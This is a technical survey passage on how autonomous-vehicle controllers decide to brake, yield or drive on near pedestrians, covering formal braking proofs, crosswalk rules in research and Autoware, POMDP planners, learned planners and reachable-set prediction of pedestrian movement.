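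Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a theorem for robots whose brakes may deliver only a fraction of the deceleration b that the controller requests, down to a known minimum fraction Δ. Their example is a robot that accelerates on good ground and then has to brake on slippery ground. The braking distance in the safety check becomes v²/(2bΔ), where v is the robot's speed, and the check must also allow for the distance the robot might cover before its next decision. If b is 8 m/s² and Δ is 0.6, the braking distance from 7 m/s rises from 3.1 to 5.1 metres.

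The check allows for measurement errors in the same way. If the robot's speed could be higher than its sensors indicate, the check uses the highest possible speed, and if the robot's position is uncertain, it adds the largest possible error to the required distance. A car that measures its speed as 7 m/s with an error of up to 0.5 m/s would have to plan for 7.5 m/s.

An AV that always planned for the worst possible conditions would be almost useless. If it always allowed for ice, it would have to start braking 28 metres before every pedestrian, even in warm weather. Companies can avoid this by restricting where and when their cars drive, such as by keeping them off the road in freezing weather. Mitsch and colleagues also note that a robot can use the braking available on its current terrain if it knows how much there is. A car that detected ice could then slow down. With a trigger distance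 of 15.75 metres and a deceleration of 1 m/s², it would have to travel at about 5 m/s or less.

The worst case is different when the object ahead is a moving car. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved that the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is safe. RSS is a set of formal rules for avoiding collisions, proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. In its worst case, the rear car brakes only as hard as it is guaranteed to, while the front car brakes as hard as it can. If the front car's speed is zero and the rear car doesn't accelerate during its reaction time, the distance reduces to v·τ + v²/(2a). RSS has separate rules for pedestrians, because people can change direction more easily than cars.

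### Proving a stop for a controller that acts at intervals

The stopping condition assumes that the controller responds as soon as the car reaches the trigger distance, but a real controller only checks at intervals. If at one check the car has just enough room to stop, and it then accelerates until the next check, it may no longer have enough room.

Researchers often prove the safety of such controllers with hybrid programs. A hybrid program combines decisions made at particular moments, such as choosing an acceleration, with continuous motion described by differential equations. It can leave choices open, so that one proof covers every value a planner might choose. Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating properties of these programs, and the KeYmaera X software helps researchers prove those properties.

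Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, used this method to prove that a car stops at or before a critical position. In the side-road scene, this position would be just short of the pedestrian's path. Their program repeats three steps:

1. The planner requests an acceleration, and another part of the system supplies the critical position.
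2. A safety controller accepts the request if it is safe, and otherwise brakes as hard as the car can.
3. The car moves for at most T seconds before the controller acts again.

To decide whether a request is safe, the simplest version of the controller assumes that the car will accelerate at its maximum rate A until the next check and then brake at its full rate B. The distance left must be at least:

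vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. With v = 7 m/s, A = 2 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², the car needs 4.9 metres if the controller acts continuously. It needs 5.2 metres if the controller acts every 0.03 seconds, 5.9 metres if it acts every 0.1 seconds and 10.2 metres if it acts every 0.5 seconds.

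The proof depends on an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and remains true however many times the program repeats. Here the invariant is that the distance left to the critical position is at least v²/(2B), the car's braking distance. There are two cases to check:

- If the controller accepts the request, the formula above ensures that the car will still have enough room at the end of the interval, even if it accelerates as hard as possible.
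- If the controller brakes, the distance left shrinks at v metres per second. The braking distance v²/(2B) also shrinks at v metres per second, because the car is slowing at exactly the rate B. If the car had enough room when it began to brake, it therefore has enough room at every later moment.

When the distance left reaches zero, the braking distance must also be zero, so the car has stopped.

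This version can be too cautious, because it assumes full acceleration even when the planner has asked the car to slow down. Selvaraj and colleagues tried replacing A with the acceleration the planner had requested, but the resulting formula was wrong when the car would stop before the next check. Suppose a car is moving at 2 m/s, the planner requests braking at 4 m/s², full braking is 8 m/s², and the next check is one second away. The car will stop after half a second, having travelled 0.5 metres. But the formula calculates the distance as if the car then reversed for the other half-second, which gives a required distance of only 0.25 metres. If the critical position were 0.3 metres away, the controller would accept the request and the car would overshoot.

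The researchers fixed the formula by treating a stop within the interval as a separate case. They also found that the faulty formula would pass the proof if every interval had to last exactly T seconds. The car in the model can't move backwards, so if it stops early, its motion ends before the interval does, and the proof would leave out that case, including any overshoot. A proof about braking therefore has to cover the motion between checks. With the corrected formula, KeYmaera X proved that the new controller is safe and never needs to intervene earlier than the cautious one.

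These proofs cover every planner whose requests stay within the stated limits, and every positive value of A, B and T. They assume that the car delivers the requested deceleration exactly and without delay, and that whenever the system supplies a new critical position, the car still has room to stop before it. The proofs therefore don't cover a pedestrian who steps out inside the braking distance. Selvaraj and colleagues turned each assumption into a requirement for another part of the car, and those parts have to be checked separately.

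### From the model to the software

A correct proof about a model doesn't show that the car's code matches the model. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a car that approaches a stop sign, controlled by a short Java program. The physical model uses exact real numbers, but the program stores distance and speed as whole numbers, so rounding can make its measurements slightly wrong. If the model uses metres, the program works in centimetres. To compensate for the rounding, the braking test treats the car as one centimetre closer to the sign and one centimetre per second faster than the rounded measurements indicate.

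The researchers used one proof tool to show that the program brakes whenever it should, even when a number is too large for the computer to store as an integer. They used another to show that a car that brakes this way satisfies the same braking invariant as before, x + v²/(2B) ≤ s, where x is the car's position and s is the position of the sign. They then used their new logic to combine the two results into a proof that the car never passes the sign. Software checked the two separate proofs and the general rules for combining them, but the researchers only sketched the combined proof by hand. The result assumes that the stopping point is fixed and that the brakes respond exactly as the program commands.

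Proving every line of a large driving system in this way would be very difficult. An alternative is to prove properties of a simplified model, then monitor whether the real software stays within that model. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) does this for the part of Autoware that follows a planned path. The proof shows that if the car satisfies certain conditions at every control step, it stays close to the path and is travelling at about the right speed when it reaches a target point.

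Ishii tested this in two simulators, on 163 routes through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the car met all the conditions and reached the target in 84% of the recorded stretches in one simulator and 77% in the other. Whenever the car met the conditions, it reached the target, so the monitor was reliable when it indicated success. The proof does not guarantee success in the remaining stretches, although the car reached the target in some of them.

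The tests contained no pedestrians, and the controller's commands were limited to 1 m/s², so they provide little evidence about emergency stops. But they help in setting the margin m. If a car can miss its planned position by 0.2 to 0.4 metres in a simulator, planning to stop ten centimetres from a pedestrian's path leaves too little room for error.

Some systems are harder to analyse because a neural network chooses the braking force directly from a camera image. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes one such test problem, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The model updates the distance and speed every 0.05 seconds. A second neural network replaces the camera and generates an image for each distance, with small variations. A proof about this model accounts for some errors in interpreting images, but only for images that the second network can generate.

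### Fallback controllers that override the planner

The safety controller that Selvaraj and colleagues verified is a fallback controller. A complex planner drives the car most of the time, and a much simpler controller takes over when the planner's choice could make a safe stop impossible. Engineers used this idea in the 1990s to test new control software while keeping an older, trusted version as a backup. Its main advantage is that researchers only have to prove the simple controller safe, so a company can retrain or replace the planner without repeating the proof.

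In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues built a fallback controller for a vehicle that moves among pedestrians and other vehicles. The vehicle's planner gives each possible path a single score that combines progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles, so a path that makes good progress can score highly even if it passes too close to someone. The fallback controller, which they adapted from verified work on preventing aircraft collisions, steps in only when the vehicle has few safe options left.

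The researchers tested the system in simulations and on a vehicle one-fifth the size of a car. In difficult simulated scenarios, the fallback controller significantly reduced collisions. The small vehicle has different brakes and tyres from a full-size car, so an engineer would need new values for the full-size car's delay and deceleration before relying on the same controller.

A fallback controller can also intervene too often, which would be uncomfortable for passengers and dangerous for the traffic behind if it always braked as hard as possible. Selvaraj and colleagues proved that their controller can instead use any deceleration between the minimum needed to stop in time and the car's maximum. The controller still gets the pedestrian's position from another part of the system, so if it uses the same detections as the planner, it will miss the same pedestrians.

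## Controllers that choose between driving on, slowing and stopping

The controller ACTA_170 has only one braking rate, and it can't drive on when that would be better than giving way. If someone steps off the far kerb of a four-lane road, the car may be able to pass several seconds before they reach its lane, in which case braking only holds up the traffic behind.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) tested a crude brake-or-go rule in 500 simulated drives among 12 pedestrians. A car that steered towards its goal at full throttle hit someone in 33% of the drives. When it also braked for any pedestrian ahead, it hit someone in 35%, which the researchers attributed to its inability to steer around people. Driving at full throttle whenever the way is clear is a poor test of careful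 driving, but the result shows that a braking rule can't make up for bad driving between encounters.

### How pedestrians choose a gap

A controller can choose better between driving on and braking if it compares the car's arrival time with the pedestrian's. Researchers describe a pedestrian's choice to cross as gap acceptance. The gap is the car's distance from the crossing divided by its speed, so a car 14 metres away at 7 m/s leaves a gap of two seconds. According to *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019), people usually don't cross if the gap is under three seconds and very probably do if it is over seven.

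Pedestrians tend to accept shorter time gaps when cars are faster, because they pay more attention to distance than to time, as Saim, Al-Shareeda and colleagues note in *Control of Automated Vehicles in Vehicle-Pedestrian Environment* (2024). Suppose someone always crosses when the nearest car is 25 metres away. At 7 m/s this is a gap of 3.6 seconds, and the car can stop gently with room to spare. At 30 mph it is only 1.9 seconds, and the car has to brake at about 5 m/s². Recent simulations take this into account. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), for example, compares how often its simulated pedestrians cross at different arrival times and vehicle speeds.

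### The four-mode controller

Kapania and colleagues designed their controller for a car driving straight towards a crosswalk that has no signals and is away from any junction. The controller calculates an acceleration from the car's speed v, the car's distance d from a stopping point three to five metres before the crosswalk, and the pedestrian's position and walking speed. It has four modes, each with a different formula for the acceleration.

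| Mode | When the controller selects it | At 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Nobody is crossing, or the car will pass well before the pedestrian | Any distance |
| Yielding | d is greater than v²/(2a_cmf) | More than 12.25 m |
| Hard braking | d is between v²/(2a_max) and v²/(2a_cmf) | 2.7 to 12.25 m |
| Speeding up | d is less than v²/(2a_max) | Less than 2.7 m |

The comfortable deceleration a_cmf is 2 m/s², and the maximum a_max is 9 m/s², which is optimistic for an ordinary car. In driving mode, the car travels at the speed limit. In yielding mode, it holds its speed until it has just enough room to stop at 2 m/s², with an allowance for the brake delay, and then brakes. If the pedestrian clears the crosswalk before braking begins, the car does not slow down.

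The controller decides whether the car can pass first by calculating its time advantage:

t_adv = (x_v − x_p)/v_p − d/v

Here x_v is the position of the car's path across the road, and x_p and v_p are the pedestrian's position and walking speed. The first term is the time the pedestrian needs to reach the car's path, and the second is the time the car needs to reach the stopping point. If the difference is more than four seconds, the car drives on.

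Suppose the car is 14 metres from the stopping point, in the lane beside the near kerb of a four-lane road with lanes 3.5 metres wide. It will reach the stopping point in 2 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s from the far kerb will take 10.2 seconds to reach the middle of the car's lane, so the car has a time advantage of 8.2 seconds and continues. A pedestrian walking at the same speed from the near kerb will take 1.5 seconds, so the car's time advantage is −0.5 seconds and it has to give way.

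After the stopping point, the car still has to cover the five metres to the crosswalk, the width of the crosswalk and its own length, or about 12.5 metres in all. That takes 1.8 seconds at 7 m/s, so with a four-second margin the car may clear the crosswalk only 2.2 seconds before the pedestrian reaches the middle of the car's lane.

State law affects two parts of this design. The time-advantage rule is suitable only where drivers need not stop for everyone on the crosswalk. The law also determines the controller's x_F, the position where the duty to the pedestrian ends. In California, x_F is the far end of the crosswalk, and in Louisiana it is the end of the car's half of the road. On the four-lane road, someone starting from the near kerb takes nearly 12 seconds to reach the far end and about six to reach the end of the car's half.

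The controller responds as soon as a pedestrian starts moving towards the crosswalk, even if they are still on the pavement. But it ignores anyone standing at the kerb, because Kapania and colleagues wanted the car to give way only once a crossing had begun. A British version would need another condition to follow Rule H2, which covers people waiting to cross.

### Errors in the printed formulas

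Some of the published formulas would not work as printed. The speed control in driving mode is a = k_s(v − v_limit), where k_s is a positive constant. With k_s = 2, a car travelling 0.5 m/s over the limit would accelerate at 1 m/s². A stationary car would never set off. The correct formula is a = k_s(v_limit − v). The formulas for the yielding and hard-braking modes contain the same sign error.

The text also gives the threshold for speeding up as v/(2a_max), without the square on v. At 7 m/s this is 0.39 seconds, which is a time rather than a distance. The algorithm and the formula for hard braking both use v²/(2a_max), which gives the correct 2.7 metres.

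Someone counts as crossing if they are on the relevant part of the crosswalk or their speed isn't zero. Taken literally, this includes a person who has crossed and is walking away down the street, and x_F matters only for people who have stopped. The text makes clear that the speed condition is meant for people moving towards the crosswalk.

The hard-braking formula, a = −v²/(2d), fails if the car overshoots the stopping point, because d becomes negative and the formula gives a positive acceleration. The researchers' test car did overshoot and still stopped, so its software must have handled this case differently.

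### Simulated crossings and trials on a real car

Kapania and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated crossings, half with their own four-mode controller and half with an alternative based on probabilities. The simulated pedestrians chose gaps at random, averaging four seconds, and walked at a constant 1.2 m/s. No car hit a pedestrian. With the four-mode controller, cars in the lane further from the pedestrian's starting point stayed at least four metres away from the pedestrian. In the nearer lane, the riskiest gaps were 1.25 to 1.75 seconds, when the car sped up and passed at least two metres to the side of the pedestrian.

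The simulation was an easy test because the speed limit was 4.5 m/s (about 10 mph) and the brakes acted without delay. Even if the simulated crossings were a fair sample of real ones, 750 crossings without a collision would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 250 crossings leads to a collision.

The researchers then tried the controller on a Hyundai Genesis G80 at a two-lane crosswalk near the Berkeley campus. The controller received the exact position and speed of a virtual pedestrian. The car approached at about 7 m/s, with a brake delay of half a second.

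| Trial | Gap | Pedestrian came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 s | Right | Gentle stop at the stopping point |
| 2 | 1.0 s | Right | Sped up and passed first |
| 3 | 7.0 s | Right | Slowed slightly |
| 4 | 2.5 s | Right | Braked at 5 m/s² and overshot |
| 5 | 3.0 s | Left | Gave way much as in trial 1 |
| 6 | 1.0 s | Left | Sped up and passed first |

In trial 4, the car stopped nearly 2.5 metres past the stopping point, which was five metres before the crosswalk, so it was still about 2.5 metres short of the crosswalk. The researchers blame the brake delay. The yielding mode brakes earlier to allow for this delay, but the hard-braking mode does not, although it has the least room for error.

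### The case for speeding up

Kapania and colleagues argue that a car without enough room to stop should clear the crosswalk quickly, because braking might leave it stopped on the crosswalk or cause it to be hit from behind. Their simulated cars passed safely this way, but only in front of people who walked at a constant speed. Someone who hurried or ran could reach the car's path sooner, and the car would then hit them at a higher speed than if it had braked or kept its speed.

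Speeding up also poses a legal problem, because the car normally drives at the speed limit and would have to exceed it. The car would also be driving across the path of someone who may have priority, although some laws, such as California's, forbid pedestrians from stepping out suddenly.

The argument about stopping on the crosswalk doesn't fit the controller's threshold, which depends on whether the car can stop at the stopping point, five metres before the crosswalk. In trial 2, a gap of one second at 7 m/s put the car seven metres from the crosswalk. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², it needed 6.6 metres to stop, so an emergency stop would in theory have left it 40 centimetres short of the crosswalk. The overshoot in trial 4 suggests that this margin is too small to rely on, but if the car had needed slightly more distance, it would still have been moving slowly when it reached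 the edge of the crosswalk.

Driving on is much easier to justify when the car is two metres from the crosswalk. If it braked, it would stop with its front about 4.6 metres past the near edge, blocking the pedestrian's way. At a steady 7 m/s, it would clear the crosswalk in about 1.4 seconds. But a car this close has already passed the stopping point, where the controller returns to driving mode and ignores the pedestrian.

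The speed-up mode also adds little speed. It ends at the stopping point, so at 7 m/s it lasts for at most 2.7 metres, in which the car gains about 0.7 m/s. The driving mode then slows the car back to the limit. The car clears the crosswalk only about a tenth of a second sooner than it would at constant speed. Nearly all the benefit comes from not braking, so a controller could hold its speed in these cases and obey the limit. It could also reserve this response for cars that can't stop before the pedestrian's path.

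### Controllers that weigh probabilities

The alternative in the 1,500 simulations was a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Thornton proposed in a 2018 dissertation. A Markov decision process describes the possible states of the world, the actions available, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each outcome. In a POMDP, part of the state is hidden. For example, the car can measure where a pedestrian is but not whether they intend to cross. The controller therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possibility, and updates it with each new observation.

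Finding the best action for every possible belief takes too much computation, so engineers use approximations. Thornton's controller used one called QMDP. It calculates how good each action would be if the hidden state were known, then averages these values, weighting each state by its probability in the belief. Suppose slowing down has a penalty of 5 points, and driving on has a penalty of 100 if the person steps out and none if they don't. If the chance of stepping out is 10%, driving on has an expected penalty of 10, so the car slows. Below 5%, driving on has the lower expected penalty, so the car drives on.

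QMDP assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next action. It therefore assigns no value to slowing down to find out what the person will do, although careful drivers often do this.

In Thornton's design, the state included the pedestrian's posture, which could be distracted, walking or stopped. Kapania and colleagues fixed the posture at "stopped", which removed one of the clues the POMDP was designed to use. The POMDP still avoided every collision, and it often braked earlier and more gently than the four-mode controller. But it also slowed down for people who were waiting for the car to pass, and for people on the far side whom the car could have passed safely. The researchers count this as lost efficiency, although slowing for someone waiting at the kerb is closer to what a driver should do under Rule H2.

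Early braking may also help the pedestrian tell what the car will do. Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues built a POMDP in which the car's movements show what it will do next, and tested it in simulation and on a self-driving car. In its yielding mode, the four-mode controller gives no such signal at first, because it holds the car's speed until the last point at which the car can stop gently.

Newer versions represent the world in more detail. In *Vec-QMDP* (2026), the hidden state is the set of paths that other road users might take. The car chooses among nine options, three sideways positions on each of three routes, and plans eight seconds ahead. Other methods simulate a sample of possible futures. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) used 150 simulations in one such method and 32 sampled futures in another. Small samples can miss rare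 behaviour. If one pedestrian in a hundred suddenly runs, there is a 72% chance that none of 32 random futures includes a pedestrian running.

The rewards treat failing to give way as a penalty that other gains can outweigh. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), which models human drivers, the driver loses 40 points for a collision and 30 for failing to give way at a zebra crossing. Getting across earns 40 points, minus half a point for each unit of time it takes. A driver who expected to wait more than 60 units of time would therefore score higher by breaking the rule, provided there was no collision.

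### Autoware's crosswalk rules

Autoware uses hand-written rules. Its *Crosswalk* documentation describes a comparison much like the time advantage. The software estimates when the car and the pedestrian would each reach the point where their paths meet. With the documentation's example settings, the car goes first if it would arrive more than four seconds before the pedestrian. It also doesn't plan to stop if the pedestrian would arrive more than 13 seconds before the car. Otherwise, it plans to stop.

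If the car can't stop gently at the preferred place, the software moves the stopping point closer to the crosswalk, up to a fixed limit. It cancels the stop only if even strong braking would not stop the car at that limit, and engineers can turn cancellation off. This is better than the four-mode controller's approach because the car uses the space in front of the crosswalk before cancelling the stop. The rules don't make the car accelerate after a cancelled stop. They also stop the car before the crosswalk if a queue ahead leaves no room on the other side, even when there are no pedestrians.

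One weakness Autoware lists is that it calculates arrival times as if the car will keep a constant speed, because the software hasn't yet planned the rest of the car's movement. If the car is about to slow for a bend, it will arrive later than predicted, so the decision can be too cautious or too aggressive. This matters for a turning car, which is usually changing speed.

Once the car has been stationary for a set time, the software stops giving way to a pedestrian who is standing still near the crosswalk, so that the car does not wait forever. In Autoware's tutorial *Driving through a crosswalk*, a dummy pedestrian stands on a crosswalk with no traffic light, outside the car's path. The car stops, waits a few seconds and then drives past. According to the tutorial, the car "will not stop again for this crosswalk", so another part of the software would have to respond if a second person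 stepped out as the car moved off.

This one-time stop would break the law in some places, such as Washington, where a driver must remain stopped while a pedestrian is on the relevant part of the road, even if the pedestrian is standing still. It also differs from the behaviour described in Autoware's instructions for drawing maps, in which the car waits until people have cleared the area. In *feat(crosswalk): forcibly stop for pedestrians that are on crosswalk poylgon*, TakahikoHasegawa97 (2026) proposed a setting that would keep the car stationary while anyone is on the crosswalk. The setting would be off by default, and the proposal was still awaiting approval in April 2026.

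The car can apply these rules only at crosswalks on its map. At an unmarked British side road, an engineer would have to add a crosswalk to the map first.

### Pedestrians who stop or turn back

These arrival times become unreliable if the pedestrian changes their mind. If the pedestrian stops, their speed is zero, and the formula for time advantage divides by zero. Saim and colleagues designed a controller for indecisive pedestrians, who may continue, stop or turn back halfway. It is a finite-state machine with five states: constant speed, braking, hard braking, dodging left and dodging right.

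The controller uses a table for each pedestrian action. The rows describe where the person is relative to the lane, and the columns describe what the car can still do. If the person will clear the lane in time, the car keeps its speed. If not, it swerves if it can, brakes if it can't swerve, and brakes hard if gentle braking isn't enough. The last column covers cases where a collision is unavoidable. Designers can use it to identify the last moment at which the car can still avoid a collision, and try to keep the car from getting that far.

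Swerving before braking is questionable because the car then passes someone who may have priority and might turn back into its new path. The tables also assume that the controller knows whether the pedestrian is continuing, waiting or turning back, but determining this is the main difficulty when the pedestrian is indecisive.

The evidence is thin. The researchers describe two simulated cases, one with a pedestrian standing in the road and the other with one walking steadily across, so neither pedestrian is indecisive. In the first, a car 30 metres away brakes from 8 m/s at 1 m/s² and stops two metres short of the pedestrian, but stopping at that rate takes 32 metres. The researchers also give braking distances of 4.3 metres at 1 m/s² and 3.3 metres at 2 m/s², which should be 32 and 16 metres at that speed. A controller that used these distances would brake far too late.

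### Planners that learn to give way

Engineers can train a neural network to drive instead of writing rules. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained one by self-play, in which many copies of the same driver share simulated streets and learn from rewards and penalties. They built the streets from a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. The rewards were for things such as reaching waypoints, avoiding other vehicles and staying on the road, but not for giving way to pedestrians.

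The researchers then tested the driver in 64 situations at crosswalks. When a pedestrian was waiting at the side of the road, it stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was walking across, it stopped in 14%, drove behind them in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%. The researchers count both stopping and driving behind the pedestrian as giving way, which together make up 85% of these crossings. Driving behind may satisfy a law that only requires drivers to yield, but where drivers must stop, the driver would have obeyed the law in only 14% of these crossings.

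Human drivers don't always stop either. At the crossings studied in *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025), drivers gave way 69% of the time at those marked with two white lines and 10% at unmarked ones. The two sets of figures come from very different tests, so they don't show whether the learned driver is better or worse than people.

The simulator gave the Tartu driver the exact position and speed of nearby road users, so better sensors would not have helped. It did not label which of them were pedestrians, though, so the driver had to infer this from their size and speed. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving past people who are waiting.

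Training on specific rules seems to help. In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), standard planners obeyed the relevant sign and also completed the route in only 2.9% to 9% of cases. A planner with extra training on the rules obeyed the sign in 96.6% of cases. Its rate was only about 81% at crosswalks and roundabouts, where it had to respond to other road users.

Learned controllers may also give way only to pedestrians who behave as expected. Aryan and colleagues trained a car and its simulated pedestrians together, which cut the share of drives with a collision to 14%. The car averaged 5.4 m/s within three metres of people on crosswalks, but 8.1 m/s, almost its top speed, near people crossing elsewhere. Crossings away from crosswalks were 13% of the total but accounted for 62% of collisions. The researchers deliberately made the pedestrians difficult and say that the 14% figure is not a safety guarantee.

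### What each controller can guarantee

Researchers could use Selvaraj and colleagues' method to prove that the four-mode controller's yielding mode stops the car in time, with the stopping point as the critical position. Kapania and colleagues left formal verification to future work. The speed-up mode would be harder to prove safe, because the proof would need an upper limit on how fast the pedestrian might move. Autoware's rules don't guarantee that the car waits for everyone on a crosswalk, but an engineer can read them to find the exact conditions under which it won't.

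An exact solution to a POMDP guarantees the highest expected reward if the model's probabilities are right. The vehicle may still fail to give way, because a small enough chance of harm can be worth the risk under the chosen rewards. For a learned planner, tests can only estimate how often it gives way in situations like the ones tested.

Engineers can combine a learned planner with fixed rules. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), a driving model from the carmaker Xiaomi proposes several manoeuvres, a separate rule-based check removes those that aren't allowed, and the system ranks the rest. If the check rejected every manoeuvre that entered a pedestrian's path before they had cleared it, the system couldn't select such a manoeuvre, however the planner had been trained. The system would still need a safe fallback in case the check rejected every proposal, and the check's reliability would depend on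 how accurately it forecast the pedestrian's movement.

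## Where the pedestrian may go next

Before an AV turns across a pedestrian's path, it must forecast where the person will be as it passes. Schwammberger and Alves avoided this problem by modelling the pedestrian as a static object, which a planner in real traffic cannot do. Forecasting only the most likely paths is risky because people sometimes take others.

A more cautious approach is to calculate a reachable set, which is all the places a road user could be at a given time under stated limits on speed and acceleration. If the car's planned movement never overlaps the pedestrian's reachable set, the two can collide only if the pedestrian exceeds those limits or the car departs from its plan. This approach doesn't require knowing what the pedestrian intends to do.

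### From a moving point to a region

In 2018, Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, developed a method for calculating these sets. They model a pedestrian as a point that can accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s² in any direction and move at up to 2 m/s, roughly the speed at which people change from walking to running. The calculation has four steps:

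1. If the person keeps walking at velocity v, they will be v·t further along the same line after t seconds.
2. By accelerating at up to a in some direction, they can end up as much as ½at² away from that point. Their possible positions therefore form a disc with that radius.
3. Once the person could have reached 2 m/s, the software cuts off any part of the disc that they could reach only by going faster.
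4. The software enlarges the region to allow for the person's body, which it treats as a circle with a radius of about 0.35 metres, and for errors in their measured position, speed and direction.

After one second, someone walking at 1.4 m/s could be anywhere in a disc of radius 0.3 metres, centred 1.4 metres ahead of where they started. After two seconds, the radius is 1.2 metres and the centre is 2.8 metres ahead. This disc extends 4 metres from the starting point, but the limit on the pedestrian's speed reduces that to 3.7 metres.

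To save computing time, the software calculates a region slightly larger than the true reachable set. Each calculation covers a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, instead of a single moment, so the software doesn't miss a person who crosses the car's path between two checks. The larger region may make the car brake unnecessarily, but it includes every place the modelled person could reach.

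The acceleration limit also applies to slowing down. Under this limit, someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs 2.3 seconds and 1.6 metres to stop, although most people can stop within a step or two. If a pedestrian stops suddenly, they could therefore still be in the path of a car that planned to pass just behind them. If the software measures a higher speed or acceleration than the model allows, it raises the limit to slightly above the measured value, but it can do this only after the person has begun to move that way.

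### The area that traffic rules allow

Vehicles that relied only on pedestrians' movement limits would hold up too much traffic. A person standing on the pavement could move 6.7 metres in any direction in five seconds, so vehicles would have to treat at least one lane as blocked whenever anybody stood near the kerb.

Koschi and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the region where the person may legally go, based on the Vienna Convention. Initially, this part includes only the pavement and any crossing where the person has priority. Four constraints exclude the rest of the road, and the software drops each one when the person breaks it or can no longer obey it.

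| Constraint | When the software drops it | What it adds to the set |
|---|---|---|
| The person does not walk in the road | Any part of the person is in the road | A strip one metre wide along the edge of the road |
| The person stops before entering the road | They can no longer stay within the allowed area | A disc as large as their stopping distance, assuming they slow at 0.6 m/s² |
| The person does not cross away from a crossing | They have gone too far into the road, or are moving too fast, to be stopping | A corridor two metres wide, straight across the road |
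| The person uses a crossing only when they have priority | They are on a crossing without priority, or are already crossing the road elsewhere | All crossings, including those with a red light |

In one example, a pedestrian has just stepped into the road at 1.4 m/s, away from any crossing. The software adds the strip and the disc, but the set doesn't reach the other side of the road. Half a second later, the person has taken another step and sped up to 1.58 m/s, so the software adds the corridor and predicts that they may cross. Until then, an approaching car's planner is using a set that rules out a full crossing.

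The method suits the side-road scene better than this example implies, because it gives pedestrians priority over turning vehicles at junctions without lights. If the map includes a crossing at the mouth of the side road, the software counts it from the start as a place the person may go. However, an unmarked British side road may have no crossing on the map. The software would then predict that a person standing at the kerb will stay on the pavement, because they can still obey the rule.

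Applying traffic rules to the prediction weakens its guarantee. If the software uses only limits on how pedestrians can move, the set of predicted positions covers everyone who stays within those limits. Once it also applies the rules, the set can leave out a person who is behaving legally now but steps into the road a moment later. Koschi and colleagues suggest dropping the rule-based constraints early in some situations, such as when a child is playing beside the road.

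### Tests with recorded pedestrians

The researchers checked the movement limits against recordings of 11 pedestrians, made from a moving vehicle. They predicted each person's position up to two seconds ahead, for a total of 7,008 seconds. The person was inside the predicted region every time, even when the predictions extended to five seconds. Each prediction took 23 milliseconds, much less than the half-second brake delay.

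Full coverage is not conclusive, because the researchers included only people who were walking and the measured speeds were uncertain by as much as 1.5 m/s. For someone walking at 1.4 m/s, that error would raise the model's speed limit to about 3 m/s, which would make the predicted region much bigger and the pedestrian much less likely to end up outside it.

A second test used 389 pedestrians from a street scene in Zurich, with smaller measurement errors, and again found full coverage. But the limit of 0.6 m/s² comes from the same dataset, so these people could be expected to stay within it. Neither test shows how often a child running after a ball or an adult hurrying for a bus would leave the region.

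The researchers tested the full-coverage claim only for the movement limits. They illustrated the traffic-rule constraints with examples and left further validation to future studies.

They also used the sets to plan emergency manoeuvres. In one simulated scenario, a pedestrian has just walked onto a crossing against a red light as a car approaches at 13.8 m/s. The car can avoid the predicted set only by swerving into the next lane, which might be occupied. If it had slowed to 12.5 m/s on its approach, it could also have braked in time.

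### Who reaches the path first

Suppose the AV in the side-road scene is travelling at 7 m/s and a person is standing 1.5 metres from its path. If they accelerate from rest at 0.6 m/s², the most the model allows, they need √(2 × 1.5/0.6), or about 2.2 seconds, to reach the path. Someone already walking towards it at 1.4 m/s needs 1.1 seconds, or 0.9 seconds if they also accelerate at that rate. The edge of the person's body reaches the path slightly sooner.

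With a half-second brake delay, the car takes 4 seconds to stop when braking gently at 2 m/s² and 1.4 seconds when braking hard in an emergency at 8 m/s². The standing person could therefore enter the car's path before it finishes a gentle stop, but not before it finishes an emergency stop. The walking person could enter the path before the car finishes either kind of stop.

A slow stop is safe if the car begins it far enough away, so these times alone do not determine whether the car would hit anyone. The car must be able either to stop before the person's path or to clear it before they arrive. An emergency stop takes 6.6 metres. A car 4.5 metres long can clear the path first if its front is no more than 7t − 4.5 metres away, where t is the time until the person arrives.

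| Person, 1.5 m from the car's path | Time to reach it | Car can pass first from | Car can stop from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, then accelerating at 0.6 m/s² | 2.2 s | 11.2 m or less | 6.6 m or more |
| Walking steadily at 1.4 m/s | 1.1 s | 3.0 m or less | 6.6 m or more |
| Walking at 1.4 m/s and speeding up | 0.9 s | 1.8 m or less | 6.6 m or more |

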